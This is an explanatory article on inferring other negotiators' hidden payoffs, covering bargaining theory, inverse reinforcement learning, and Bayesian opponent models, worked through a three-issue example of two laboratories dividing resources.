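# Estimating other players' payoffs during bargaining

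## Bargaining when payoffs are hidden

In a negotiation, two or more players look for a deal that all of them will accept. Whether a player accepts depends on how much the deal is worth to it, and each player usually knows this only for itself. Estimating other players' payoffs during bargaining means using what they offer, refuse, accept and say to infer how much each possible deal is worth to them, early enough to use the estimate in the negotiation.

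Early game theorists set aside the problem of hidden payoffs. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that two bargainers each fully know the other's tastes. By December 1957, Harsanyi had addressed the opposite case in *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents' Utility Function* (1957). Computer scientists began to automate negotiation in the early 1980s, and from about 1997 they designed agents that try to learn about the other side. They call an agent's running estimate of another player an opponent model. "Counterpart" is a better word than "opponent", since both sides can gain from a good estimate.

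### Two laboratories and three resources

Suppose two research laboratories, North and South, have to divide machine time, office space and staff. Each of these is an issue, meaning an item that the players must settle. For each issue, North can get all of it, South can get all of it, or the labs can split it in half. A deal sets one of these outcomes for every issue, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible deals.

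A utility function (or payoff function) gives each possible deal a number that says how good it is for one player. The usual form is additive:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ(xᵢ)

In this formula, x is a deal and xᵢ is its value on issue i. The function vᵢ scores that value between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the issue's weight, the share of the player's utility that depends on it. The weights add up to 1. For both labs, getting a whole resource scores 1, half scores 0.5 and none scores 0. The labs differ in their weights and in what they get if they make no deal.

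| | Machine time | Office space | Staff | Utility if there is no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| South | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), describes additivity as the most common assumption about the structure of utility. Additivity makes calculation easy but ignores any dependence between issues. For example, if staff were useless to South without machines to run, no set of weights could express that.

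The last column of the table gives each lab's reservation value, which is the utility it gets without a deal. A lab should refuse any offer worth less than this. North has no alternative to a deal, while South has one worth 0.5, perhaps a standing arrangement with a third lab.

The labs bargain by alternating offers. One proposes a complete deal, and the other either accepts, which ends the negotiation, or refuses and makes its own proposal. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a version in which two players divide a pie of size 1, and each round of delay multiplies player 1's payoff by d₁ and player 2's by d₂. Only one division of the pie is then a perfect equilibrium (neither player could do better by changing its strategy at any stage of the game), and player 1, who proposes first, gets (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). With d₁ = 0.9, player 1 gets 0.53 of the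 pie against an equally patient player and 0.71 against one with d₂ = 0.8. Even when the players disagree only about the size of their shares, the right demand depends on how much delay reduces the other side's payoff.

Software agents mostly use the same protocol with a deadline, which is either a time limit or a maximum number of rounds. If they haven't agreed by then, both sides fall back on their reservation values. For three or more parties, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) lists a "stacked" variant as the most widely adopted. In this variant, any agent may make a new proposal or accept the latest one. A deadline also limits what an agent can learn. Baarslag and colleagues point out that with unlimited time, an agent could try a large number of proposals and study the replies. The amount of evidence available before the deadline varies, since people may exchange as few as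 ten offers in a whole negotiation, while programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute.

### Which deals are worth finding

Halving all three resources looks fair, but it gives each lab a utility of only 0.5 and wastes a good deal of value. If North takes the machines, South takes the staff and they halve the office space, each lab gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Both labs gain from the same total resources because each gives up the resource it cares about least.

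A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal is better for one player without being worse for another, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such deals. Seven of the 27 deals in the example lie on the frontier, but the half-and-half deal does not. The seven run from "everything to South" to "everything to North", with the machines passing to North first, then the space, then the staff.

North prefers one end of the frontier and South the other, so the frontier alone does not determine who gets what. Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The players should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both. Removing possible deals that they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Nash proved that only one point meets these conditions, the one that maximises the product of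 the two players' gains over no deal.

In the example, the Nash point is "machines to North, space and staff to South", which gives North 0.6 and South 0.9. The gains over no deal are 0.6 and 0.4, with a product of 0.24. The deal worth 0.75 to each lab has gains of 0.75 and 0.25, with a product of only about 0.19. South's fallback shifts the result in its favor. Nash also allowed lotteries between deals, but they do not change the point in this case. Some texts, including *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020), define the Nash point as the deal with the highest product of utilities rather than of gains. The two definitions agree only when failing to reach a deal is worth zero to both players. Here, the definition based on utilities would pick the deal worth 0.75 to each lab.

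Finding the frontier or the Nash point requires both players' utility functions. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter nine goods, and a table lists what each good is worth to each of them. A real negotiator typically knows only their own valuations.

### What North can see and what it cannot

North knows the rules, the 27 deals, its own weights and the full record of past offers, but not South's weights. AI researchers call such a negotiation partially observable, because its true state includes South's payoffs and North sees only signs that depend on them. These signs include South's offers, its refusals, what it says, and its acceptance if it accepts.

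*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) gives a seller five rounds to agree with a simulated buyer on the price of a package of car options. The seller sees the package, the bargaining so far, and the buyer's age band, income band, household stage and main use for the car. The seller does not see the buyer's willingness to pay, patience, walk-away threshold or taste for particular features. Across 7,500 negotiations, the language models acting as sellers closed more than 99% of their deals. The best model earned an average of $6,749, compared with $6,572 for a seller that acted at random and $14,774 for a simple rule that made gradual concessions. Lei measured profits, not the sellers' beliefs about buyers, so the models may have misjudged what buyers would pay or may just have asked for too little. Either way, a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a negotiator has understood the other side.

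In PrefBench, all the hidden information belongs to a simulated buyer. When every player has hidden information and chooses its own moves, the appropriate model is a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own observations and rewards. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models negotiation this way.

### Types and beliefs

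When neither side knows the other's payoffs, reasoning about the other side leads to an infinite regress. North's best offer depends on what it thinks South wants. South's replies depend on what South thinks North wants, so North also needs a belief about that, then a belief about what South thinks that belief is, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to stop this regress that game theorists still use.

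Harsanyi defined a player's type as everything the player privately knows, including its own payoffs and its information about the others. He then imagined that a lottery draws every player's type before the game begins. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery, so each can work out how probable each type of counterpart is, given its own type. A single probability distribution therefore replaces the endless series of beliefs about other players' beliefs. The lottery also turns a game whose rules are partly unknown ("incomplete information") into one with known rules and an unseen first move ("imperfect information"), which game theory could already handle. The method assumes that everyone agrees on the odds, and Harsanyi devoted a later part of the work to players whose probabilities cannot all come from one shared lottery.

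*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models as price negotiators, uses a current version of the scheme. The counterpart's type consists of its reservation price, its urgency and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. At each round the agent has the public history, its own private information, and a belief that assigns a probability to each possible counterpart type. Types can be much simpler. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a payment, and the buyer's demand is either high or low.

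In the running example, North knows South's reservation value and knows that South's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but not which weight belongs to which resource. The three weights can be assigned to the resources in six ways, so North has six hypotheses about South. With no reason to favour any of them, North starts by giving each a probability of one sixth, then revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as offers come in.

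| South's weights (machines, space, staff) | South's utility if North takes the machines, South the staff, and they halve the space | The most North can get from a deal that leaves South at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.9 |

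If North proposes the exchange in the middle column without learning anything first, it has an even chance of making an offer South ought to refuse, because three of the six hypotheses put South below its fallback of 0.5. The last column shows how much is at stake for North. If South had the same weights as North, their utilities would add up to 1 in every deal, so North could get at most 0.5 from a deal acceptable to South. If South cares most about staff, some acceptable deals are worth 0.9 to North.

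The list is convenient partly because it includes South's real weights. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, warn that beliefs over a fixed set of types cannot show that the set is wrong. If South's real weights were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which are not on the list, North's six probabilities would still add up to 1, and one of the six hypotheses might come to look nearly certain.

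### Why South does not simply say

North could ask the other player directly. A separate body of research, on preference elicitation, studies programs that ask people what they want. Much of it concerns programs that help a user make decisions, and such a user is willing to answer, or at least has no wish to mislead the program. A counterpart in bargaining has more mixed interests and may want to mislead North.

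Suppose South truthfully tells North its weights. The labs can now avoid the wasteful half-and-half deal, which gives South exactly what it would get by walking away. But North also knows South's reservation value, so it can see that South would do slightly better by accepting "machines and space to North, staff to South" than by leaving. That deal gives North 0.9 and South 0.6, so telling North its weights could help North take most of the improvement. If North had been less sure how little South would accept, South might have held out for 0.75, or for the 0.9 it gets at the Nash point.

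Baarslag and colleagues say this fear of exploitation leads negotiators to keep their preferences private, even though sharing them can help both sides. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) notes that self-interested negotiators with private information generally cannot reach Pareto-efficient agreements, because they have incentives to withhold that information. It therefore treats the deals that fully honest parties could reach as an upper bound. Disclosure can also be partial. In a bargaining game in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), each player has a private outside offer and may choose to reveal only whether its value is above or below a set threshold.

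### The four things that agents estimate

Since asking is unreliable, the agent has to infer the counterpart's payoffs from its behaviour. Baarslag and colleagues surveyed opponent models from about 1997 to 2014 and found that the designs vary widely, but between them they try to learn only four attributes of the counterpart.

- **Preferences.** How does South value the possible deals? An estimate can be coarse, such as a set of offers that South would probably accept, or as fine as a full utility function. To find Pareto-optimal deals over several issues, North needs at least South's ranking of the deals.
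- **Acceptance.** Which offers would South take? When price is the only issue, the reservation value answers this completely, because everyone knows that sellers like high prices and buyers like low ones. With several issues, agents instead estimate the probability that the counterpart will accept each deal.
- **Deadline.** When must South finish? Players tend to concede sharply as their time runs out, so an agent with a later deadline can gain by stalling.
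- **Bidding strategy.** How will South's offers change from round to round? Some negotiators hold firm until almost the end, a tactic known in the field as Boulware. Others, called Conceders, drop quickly towards their reservation value.

The first of these concerns what the counterpart wants, and the last concerns what it will do. An agent can forecast a counterpart's actions without modeling the reasons for them. Fictitious play, the oldest method that Albrecht and Stone describe, takes the frequencies of a player's past actions as the probabilities of its next one. Such forecasts are hard to extend to new situations. An agent that has estimated the counterpart's utility function can work out what the counterpart would choose among deals that nobody has yet proposed, provided that the counterpart chooses what is best for it.

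Estimating preferences is difficult in practice without also assuming something about strategy. Suppose South first demands everything, then gives up half of the machine time in its second offer. South may care little about the machines, or it may value them but have made a large concession because it is in a hurry to agree. To choose between these explanations, North needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a player with given payoffs picks its actions.

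## What behaviour can reveal about a payoff function

A third possible explanation for South's early concession on machine time is that South likes to open with a generous gesture. In that case, giving up half of the machines suggests a high weight on them. The same offer can therefore be evidence for or against a high weight, depending on how North assumes South behaves.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's payoffs, which the field calls rewards, from its actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a behaviour model as a function f that turns a payoff function U into a policy, a rule for how the player acts in every situation. A player with payoffs U follows the policy f(U), so estimating the payoffs means working back from f(U) to U.

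A payoff function is identifiable if no other payoff function predicts the same behaviour. If U₁ and U₂ predict the same behaviour, so that f(U₁) = f(U₂), no number of offers will separate them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that behaviour does not identify payoffs without further restrictions, partly because it provides fewer numbers than there are unknowns. By their count, 20 numbers completely describe the behaviour of a player with 3 possible actions in each of 10 situations, but it takes 321 to describe the player's payoffs, beliefs about what will follow each action and attitude to delay.

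### Payoffs that would explain anything

If South valued all 27 deals equally, any offer South made would be a best offer. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the general problem degeneracy. Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, and a constant reward is always one of them. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out a constant reward, but the preference for a large margin comes from the analyst, not the data. The same problem arises with several players. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that a game in which every payoff is zero fits any equilibrium, and they estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit instead of picking one.

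Less obvious payoff functions can also fit the same behaviour. If South's negotiator got a bonus on entering each round and paid it back, adjusted for delay, on leaving, the bonuses would cancel over the whole negotiation and South would behave the same way. Rawat and Rust warn that the cancellation depends on how one situation leads to the next. If the labs changed the protocol, two payoff functions that had fitted South's past behaviour equally well could predict different behaviour. The additive formula avoids this ambiguity by assuming that payoffs depend only on the final deal, which would be false for a negotiator who enjoys haggling.

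### Rankings, distances and units

If South never made a mistake and North could watch it choose between every pair of deals, North would learn South's complete ranking but not its weights. For example, weights of 0.03 on machines, 0.29 on space and 0.68 on staff put the 27 deals in the same order as weights of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. In both cases, half of the staff matters more to South than all the machines and space together, and half of the space matters more than all the machines.

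Choices between gambles would reveal more. If South is indifferent between one deal for certain and a coin toss between two others, the first deal's utility is halfway between theirs. With enough choices of this kind, North could work out the relative sizes of the differences in utility between all the deals. It still could not find the unit or zero point of South's utility function U, because replacing U with aU + b, for any positive a, changes none of South's choices.

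Giving a player's worst deal a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1 fixes the zero point and unit of that player's scale by convention. The reservation value is on the same scale, so South's 0.5 means that South values walking away halfway between its worst deal and its best. The 0.5 can't be read in North's units, so it doesn't mean that South's alternative is worth half as much as North's best deal.

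### The noisy choice rule

Negotiators seldom offer each other coin tosses, but they do choose inconsistently, and inconsistency carries similar information. The usual behaviour model for it is Boltzmann rationality, also called the softmax or logit rule:

P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

Here P(x) is the probability of choosing deal x, the sum runs over all available deals, and β measures how consistent the player is. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks its best deal. Computer scientists tend to treat the randomness as error. In the economists' version that Rawat and Rust describe, the player always does what is best for it, but the observer can't see some of its reasons.

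Dividing the probabilities of two deals and taking logarithms gives

log(P(x)/P(y)) = β(U(x) − U(y))

So the odds of South choosing one deal over another reveal how much the two deals' payoffs to South differ. A constant payoff function no longer fits any behaviour, since it predicts that South will choose all deals equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point against the common view that the problem is hopeless.

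But β and U appear only as a product, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every utility. With South's true weights, a deal that gives it only the staff is worth 0.6, and one that gives it only the office space is worth 0.3. If β is 5, South prefers the staff deal 82% of the time, and it would do so just as often if β were 10 and the gap only 0.15. A careless player with a strong preference therefore looks the same as a careful player with a mild one.

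The convention that weights add up to 1 separates β from the weights. Suppose the odds show that β times the weight is 0.5 for machines, 1.5 for space and 3 for staff. These add up to 5, so β must be 5 and the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses a similar convention to estimate payoffs and consistency together, and shows that the relative importance of the features is still correct if the assumed scale is wrong. North can therefore learn that South cares six times as much about staff as about machines without learning how much South cares about either.

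Skalse and Abate prove that an estimator with the wrong β still ranks a player's possible policies correctly, because the error only scales the inferred payoffs up or down. The Boltzmann model tolerates no other kind of error if the whole ranking must be correct. To identify only the player's best policy, it is enough that the player takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. Mistakes about patience are much more serious. Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor, which sets how much a delay reduces a payoff, can make the inferred payoffs very wrong. This is a problem in bargaining, where a negotiator's patience is usually as hidden as its preferences.

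The rule also must change before North can apply it to offers. As stated above, it describes a player choosing between deals that will take effect, but North may refuse what South proposes. If South looks ahead, it weighs each offer by what it expects to follow, including the chance of a refusal. The expected value of *making* offer x then replaces U(x), and North can infer from the odds only differences between those expected values. To recover the value of the deals themselves, North has to know or assume what South believes about North. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but that is a strong assumption here because South cannot see North's payoffs either.

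### Preferences and irrationality

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in five steps that an observer cannot learn both a player's biases and its preferences from observation alone, however much data there is.

1. Behaviour comes from two hidden things: a reward function R, which is what the player wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the player's skill, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the result, p(R).
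2. Let the observer know that result perfectly. Every pair of planner and reward function that would produce it is still a candidate.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only the planner that ignores R and always acts in that way. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. No candidate can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, since the behaviour follows from it, and some absurd candidates come close to that minimum. One is a player that wants nothing and acts out of pure habit. Another is a player whose only reward is for doing exactly what it does.
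5. Every sensible candidate also has a mirror image, with the reward function and the planner both reversed. A South that wants to lose its staff, and that always picks whatever is worst for it, makes the same offers as a South that wants staff and bargains well. The reversed description is hardly any longer.

The third step is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. The fourth and fifth depend on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to limit their claim to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that North can't use simplicity to tell whether South wants staff or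 wants to be rid of them.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. In bargaining, modest assumptions rule out many payoff functions. If South tends to choose better deals over worse ones, we can rule out the payoff function that reverses its preferences. We can also rule out indifference, unless South chooses all deals equally often. If payoffs depend on the deal reached and not on the act of making an offer, we can rule out a payoff function that rewards South for following its own habits. I would not call either assumption safe in every case, but a negotiator that rejected both would have no reason to look at offers.

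They leave ordinary biases in place, such as sticking to a demand because one has already announced it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's structured irrationality gave better estimates of their rewards than assuming perfect rationality. Skalse and Abate cite the same experiments as evidence that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors, though these shrink as the model improves. Some methods, including the one in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), estimate preferences and decision-making together, starting from prior probabilities for both.

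An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users whose existing beliefs distort how they take in new evidence. Watching such users can leave the bias unidentified, but a block of interventions that carry no reward makes it identifiable. The proof assumes a particular mathematical form for the bias, so the result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. North's counteroffers are interventions in a sense, but each is also a move in the negotiation and may leave North worse off.

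### An offer that fits every hypothesis

Even with a correct behaviour model and a short list of possible payoff functions, an offer may be uninformative. South opens by demanding all three resources. This gives it a utility of 1 under each of North's six hypotheses, because the weights add up to 1 however they are assigned to the resources. If South always demands its favourite deal, the demand has probability 1 under all six hypotheses. North gave each hypothesis a probability of one sixth before the demand, and updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change these probabilities.

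Noise in South's choices makes no difference. The six hypotheses assign the same three weights to different resources, so they produce the same 27 utilities in a different order, and the sum in the Boltzmann formula is the same for all of them. The demand for everything is therefore equally probable under all six hypotheses for any β, and North's probabilities would not change however often South repeated it.

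Evidence can distinguish between hypotheses only if it is more likely under some than under others. If South accepted a deal in which North takes the machines, South takes the staff and they split the space equally, North could rule out the three hypotheses under which this deal is worth less to South than its fallback of 0.5. But acceptance would also end the negotiation, so North would learn this too late to use it.

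### Which agreements need what behaviour cannot show

Whether any of this matters depends on how North will use the estimate. Skalse and Abate use the term "ambiguity tolerance" for how much uncertainty about payoffs a given use allows. Finding the Pareto frontier requires only each lab's ranking of the deals. Finding the Nash point, or using another rule to choose one deal from the frontier, requires more than these rankings.

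One of these is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a later alternative to Nash's. It selects the deal on the frontier that gives both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could have got. If no deal makes the fractions equal, as in the labs' case, a natural substitute is the deal whose smaller fraction is largest. A third rule, the utilitarian one, maximises the sum of the players' utilities.

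The table compares three deals on the frontier. In all of them North gets the machines and South gets the staff, so they differ only in the office space. The largest possible gains are 0.9 for North and 0.5 for South.

| Who gets the space | North's utility | South's utility | Product of gains | Smaller fraction of largest gain | Sum | Sum if South's utilities double | Sum if North's utilities double |
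|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Half each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| North | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Doubling all of South's utilities, including its reservation value, doubles every product of gains and leaves every fraction unchanged, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give the space to South. The result of adding utilities, however, depends on their scales. The three deals tie at 1.5 on the original scales, but doubling South's utilities gives the space to South and doubling North's gives it to North. If β halves when South's utilities double, South's behaviour stays the same, so North cannot learn from it which sum is right. Adding utilities requires a view on how one lab's satisfaction compares with the other's. Measuring both from 0 to 1 already assumes such a view, because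 it treats each lab's best deal as equally important.

Adding a constant to South's utilities doesn't change the Nash rule's result either, because the rule uses gains over no deal and the constant drops out. Vente and colleagues give a version that multiplies utilities instead of gains, so adding a constant can change its result.

If North knew only how South ranks the deals, it could list the efficient ones but could not tell which of them was the Nash point. For example, two of the sets of weights given earlier put all 27 deals in the same order. Suppose South regards having no deal as equal to getting half of the staff and nothing else. The Nash point then gives the office space to South if the weights are 0.03, 0.29 and 0.68, but to North if they are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90.

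### How much one negotiation supplies

Identifiability concerns what unlimited behaviour could show, but a negotiation is short. If North and South take turns making ten offers in total, North sees only five from South. Suppose each of the five shows whether South prefers a deal worth 0.6 to one worth 0.3, and South picks the better deal every time. A South with β = 10 would do this in 78% of cases and a South with β = 5 in 37%, so five perfect choices are only about twice as likely with the higher β.

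An agent that has little evidence from its counterpart can use evidence from other people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes KBAGENT, an automated negotiator that negotiates with each person only once. It uses a fairly small database of other people's past negotiations to estimate which proposals a newcomer will accept and which they are likely to make. The method assumes that the newcomer resembles the people in the database, so it is of little use with a counterpart whose preferences are unusual.

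Programs may exchange thousands of offers and still learn little about each other's payoffs. In the setting that Virk and colleagues analyse, the estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate ten times as accurate. But their observations are independent draws from players whose strategies stay the same, while a bargainer's offers depend on the previous ones and change as the deadline approaches. A program that repeats its opening demand until the last few seconds can send a thousand offers that reveal no more about its weights than the first did.

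## Estimating preferences from a sequence of offers

South's demand for everything fits all six of North's hypotheses equally well, so North starts to learn only when South concedes. Suppose South makes three offers and North turns down the first two:

1. South gets everything.
2. North gets the machines, and South gets the office space and the staff.
3. North gets the machines and half of the office space, and South gets the rest.

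The third offer is the exchange worth 0.75 to each lab. North knows it would get 0.75, but it needs South's weights to know what the deal is worth to South and whether to propose a different one.

Most agents use one of two families of methods to estimate a utility function from a sequence of offers. Bayesian models start from a list of possible utility functions and raise the probability of those that fit the offers. Frequency models instead count how often each value appears in the offers and how often each issue changes.

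### Building the list of hypotheses

Some early Bayesian agents chose among a set of ready-made preference profiles. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) showed how an agent could generate the profiles itself, assuming only that the counterpart's utility is additive and that its value functions have simple shapes.

Each hypothesis about the weights ranks the issues by importance, so n issues give n! hypotheses. An issue of rank r gets the weight 2r/(n(n + 1)), where the least important issue has rank 1. For three issues, the weights are always 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in some order. This approximation is crude, but Hindriks and Tykhonov cite earlier work in which knowing the order of the weights was typically enough to find good trade-offs.

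Each value function has one of three shapes. An "uphill" function means more is better, as with price for a seller, and a "downhill" function means less is better. A "triangular" function peaks in between, which might suit a buyer who wants a particular quantity of goods. The agent averages over its hypotheses, so a mixture of these shapes can approximate a more complicated curve.

A complete hypothesis combines one ranking of the issues with one shape for each issue. With n issues and m possible shapes, there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses. North needs only six, because it already knows that South wants more of every resource. If South might want less of a resource, or exactly half of it, there would be three possible shapes per issue and 6 × 27 = 162 hypotheses.

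### From offers to probabilities

A hypothesis fixes what an offer is worth to South. To work out how probable the offer is, North also needs a behaviour model.

Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that a negotiator starts with its best deal and gradually accepts less. They write u′(t) for the utility that they expect the counterpart's offer at time t to have for the counterpart, and they set it to 1 − 0.05t. Offers close to this target are the most probable:

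P(xₜ | h) ∝ exp(−(U_h(xₜ) − u′(t))² / 2σ²)

U_h(xₜ) is the offer's utility to South under hypothesis h, and σ sets how far offers may stray from the target. After each offer, North multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by this quantity, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Let σ be 0.1 and let the targets for South's three offers be 1, 0.9 and 0.75. South's opening demand leaves the probability of each hypothesis at one sixth. The table shows how the probabilities change with South's later offers.

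| South's weights (machines, space, staff) | Utility of offer 2 | Probability after offer 2 | Utility of offer 3 | Probability after offer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | under 0.001 | 0.25 | under 0.001 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 | under 0.001 | 0.35 | under 0.001 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.4 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
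| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (the truth) | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The second offer makes it likely that machines matter least to South. This is true under two of the hypotheses, which differ only in how much South values space and staff. The second offer can't distinguish between them because South was still asking for all of both. The third offer gives up some space, which would lower South's payoff by 0.3 under one hypothesis and 0.15 under the other, and the smaller loss fits the target better.

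This method works even if North's list doesn't include the exact weights. If North used Hindriks and Tykhonov's weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, it would assign the correct order a probability of about 0.72 after the same offers.

### Using the posterior to choose an offer

North estimates what a deal is worth to South by averaging the deal's value under the six hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. This gives the same result as using South's expected weights, which are now about 0.11 for machines, 0.36 for space and 0.53 for staff.

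Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent compares deals that it likes equally well and proposes the one with the highest estimated utility for the counterpart. For example, North gets 0.6 from taking either just the machines or half of the machines and all of the space. North estimates that the first deal is worth 0.89 to South and the second only 0.59, so it would propose the first. If no such swap improves the deal for the counterpart, the agent lowers its target by a fixed step.

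An average utility can hide the risk that South will refuse. North might ask for the machines and all the space, which would be worth 0.9 to North. South's estimated utility is 0.53, just above its fallback of 0.5. But there is a 23% chance that South's weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, in which case the deal is worth only 0.3 to South and it should refuse. To judge whether South will accept, North would do better to add up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which South gains from the deal, which gives 77%.

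### How much depends on the assumed pace

The example sets the targets to exactly what South's three offers are worth to South. A real negotiator would have to guess them, so North's task is easier here than it would be in practice. The next table keeps the offers and σ the same but changes the targets.

| Assumed targets | Most probable weights | Their probability | Probability of the true weights |
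|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The top row uses Hindriks and Tykhonov's own line, counting the opening demand as time 0. This line assumes that South concedes more slowly than it does, yet it makes North more confident of the truth. Assuming slow concessions favours whichever hypothesis makes South's concessions look smallest, and here that hypothesis is correct only by luck. The bottom row assumes the fast concessions of a Conceder, so North interprets the same offers as large sacrifices and becomes fairly sure that South cares more about machines than about space.

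The estimate also depends on σ. With the original targets, the true weights get a probability of 0.99 if σ is 0.05 and 0.41 if σ is 0.2. A low σ makes an agent learn faster, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that being too certain about the counterpart's tactics may lead to incorrect results.

North can still learn something under the weaker assumption that South never proposes a deal worth less than its fallback of 0.5. South's third offer then rules out the first three hypotheses in the earlier table, however fast South concedes. Unlike an acceptance, a proposal gives North this information while it can still bargain. But the other three hypotheses are left with a probability of one third each. The difference between one third and 0.71 comes from the assumption about how fast South concedes.

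Baarslag and colleagues describe another Bayesian method that doesn't assume a falling target. It gives each offer a probability equal to the offer's utility divided by the total utility of all possible offers. South's three offers would then raise the probability of the true weights from one sixth to only 0.31. The estimate changes slowly because the method treats even quite poor offers as fairly likely, but for the same reason a wrong guess about how fast the target falls can't distort it.

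The falling target assumes that the counterpart keeps conceding, so the estimates can go wrong when it stops. Suppose South makes its second offer, giving up the machines, and then repeats it twice while North's targets continue to fall to 0.75 and 0.6. South's preferences have not changed, but North now favors hypotheses in which the offer is worth less to South. North's estimated probability that machines have a weight of only 0.1 falls from 0.88 to 0.05. This can happen even if South is not trying to mislead anyone, although a player that understood the method could also fake its concessions.

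### Too many hypotheses

With ten issues and five possible shapes for each, the complete list would have about 35 trillion entries, and the agent would have to update all of them after every offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore propose a scalable variant that learns each weight and each value function separately. Each issue gets its own short list of possible weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and its own list of shapes. With 11 weights and five shapes for each of ten issues, the agent has only 160 probabilities to update.

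To update the weight of one issue, the agent takes its best estimates for all the other issues as given. It calculates the offer's value to the counterpart under each possible weight and compares the results with the target as before. The agent uses the estimates from before the offer throughout, so the order in which it updates the issues makes no difference. It ignores the opening offer when learning weights, because a negotiator's best deal does not depend on the weights.

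Learning the weights separately is faster but loses information. Suppose North does this, starting with an equal chance that each of South's weights is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6. After South's second and third offers, North's expected weights are 0.33 for machines, 0.58 for space and 0.59 for staff. The order is right, but space and staff are almost equal and the total is 1.5. The estimate for machines has not changed, because South asks for no machines in either offer and the calculation multiplies every possible weight for them by zero. On the complete list, the weights had to add up to 1, so high weights for space and staff implied a low one for machines.

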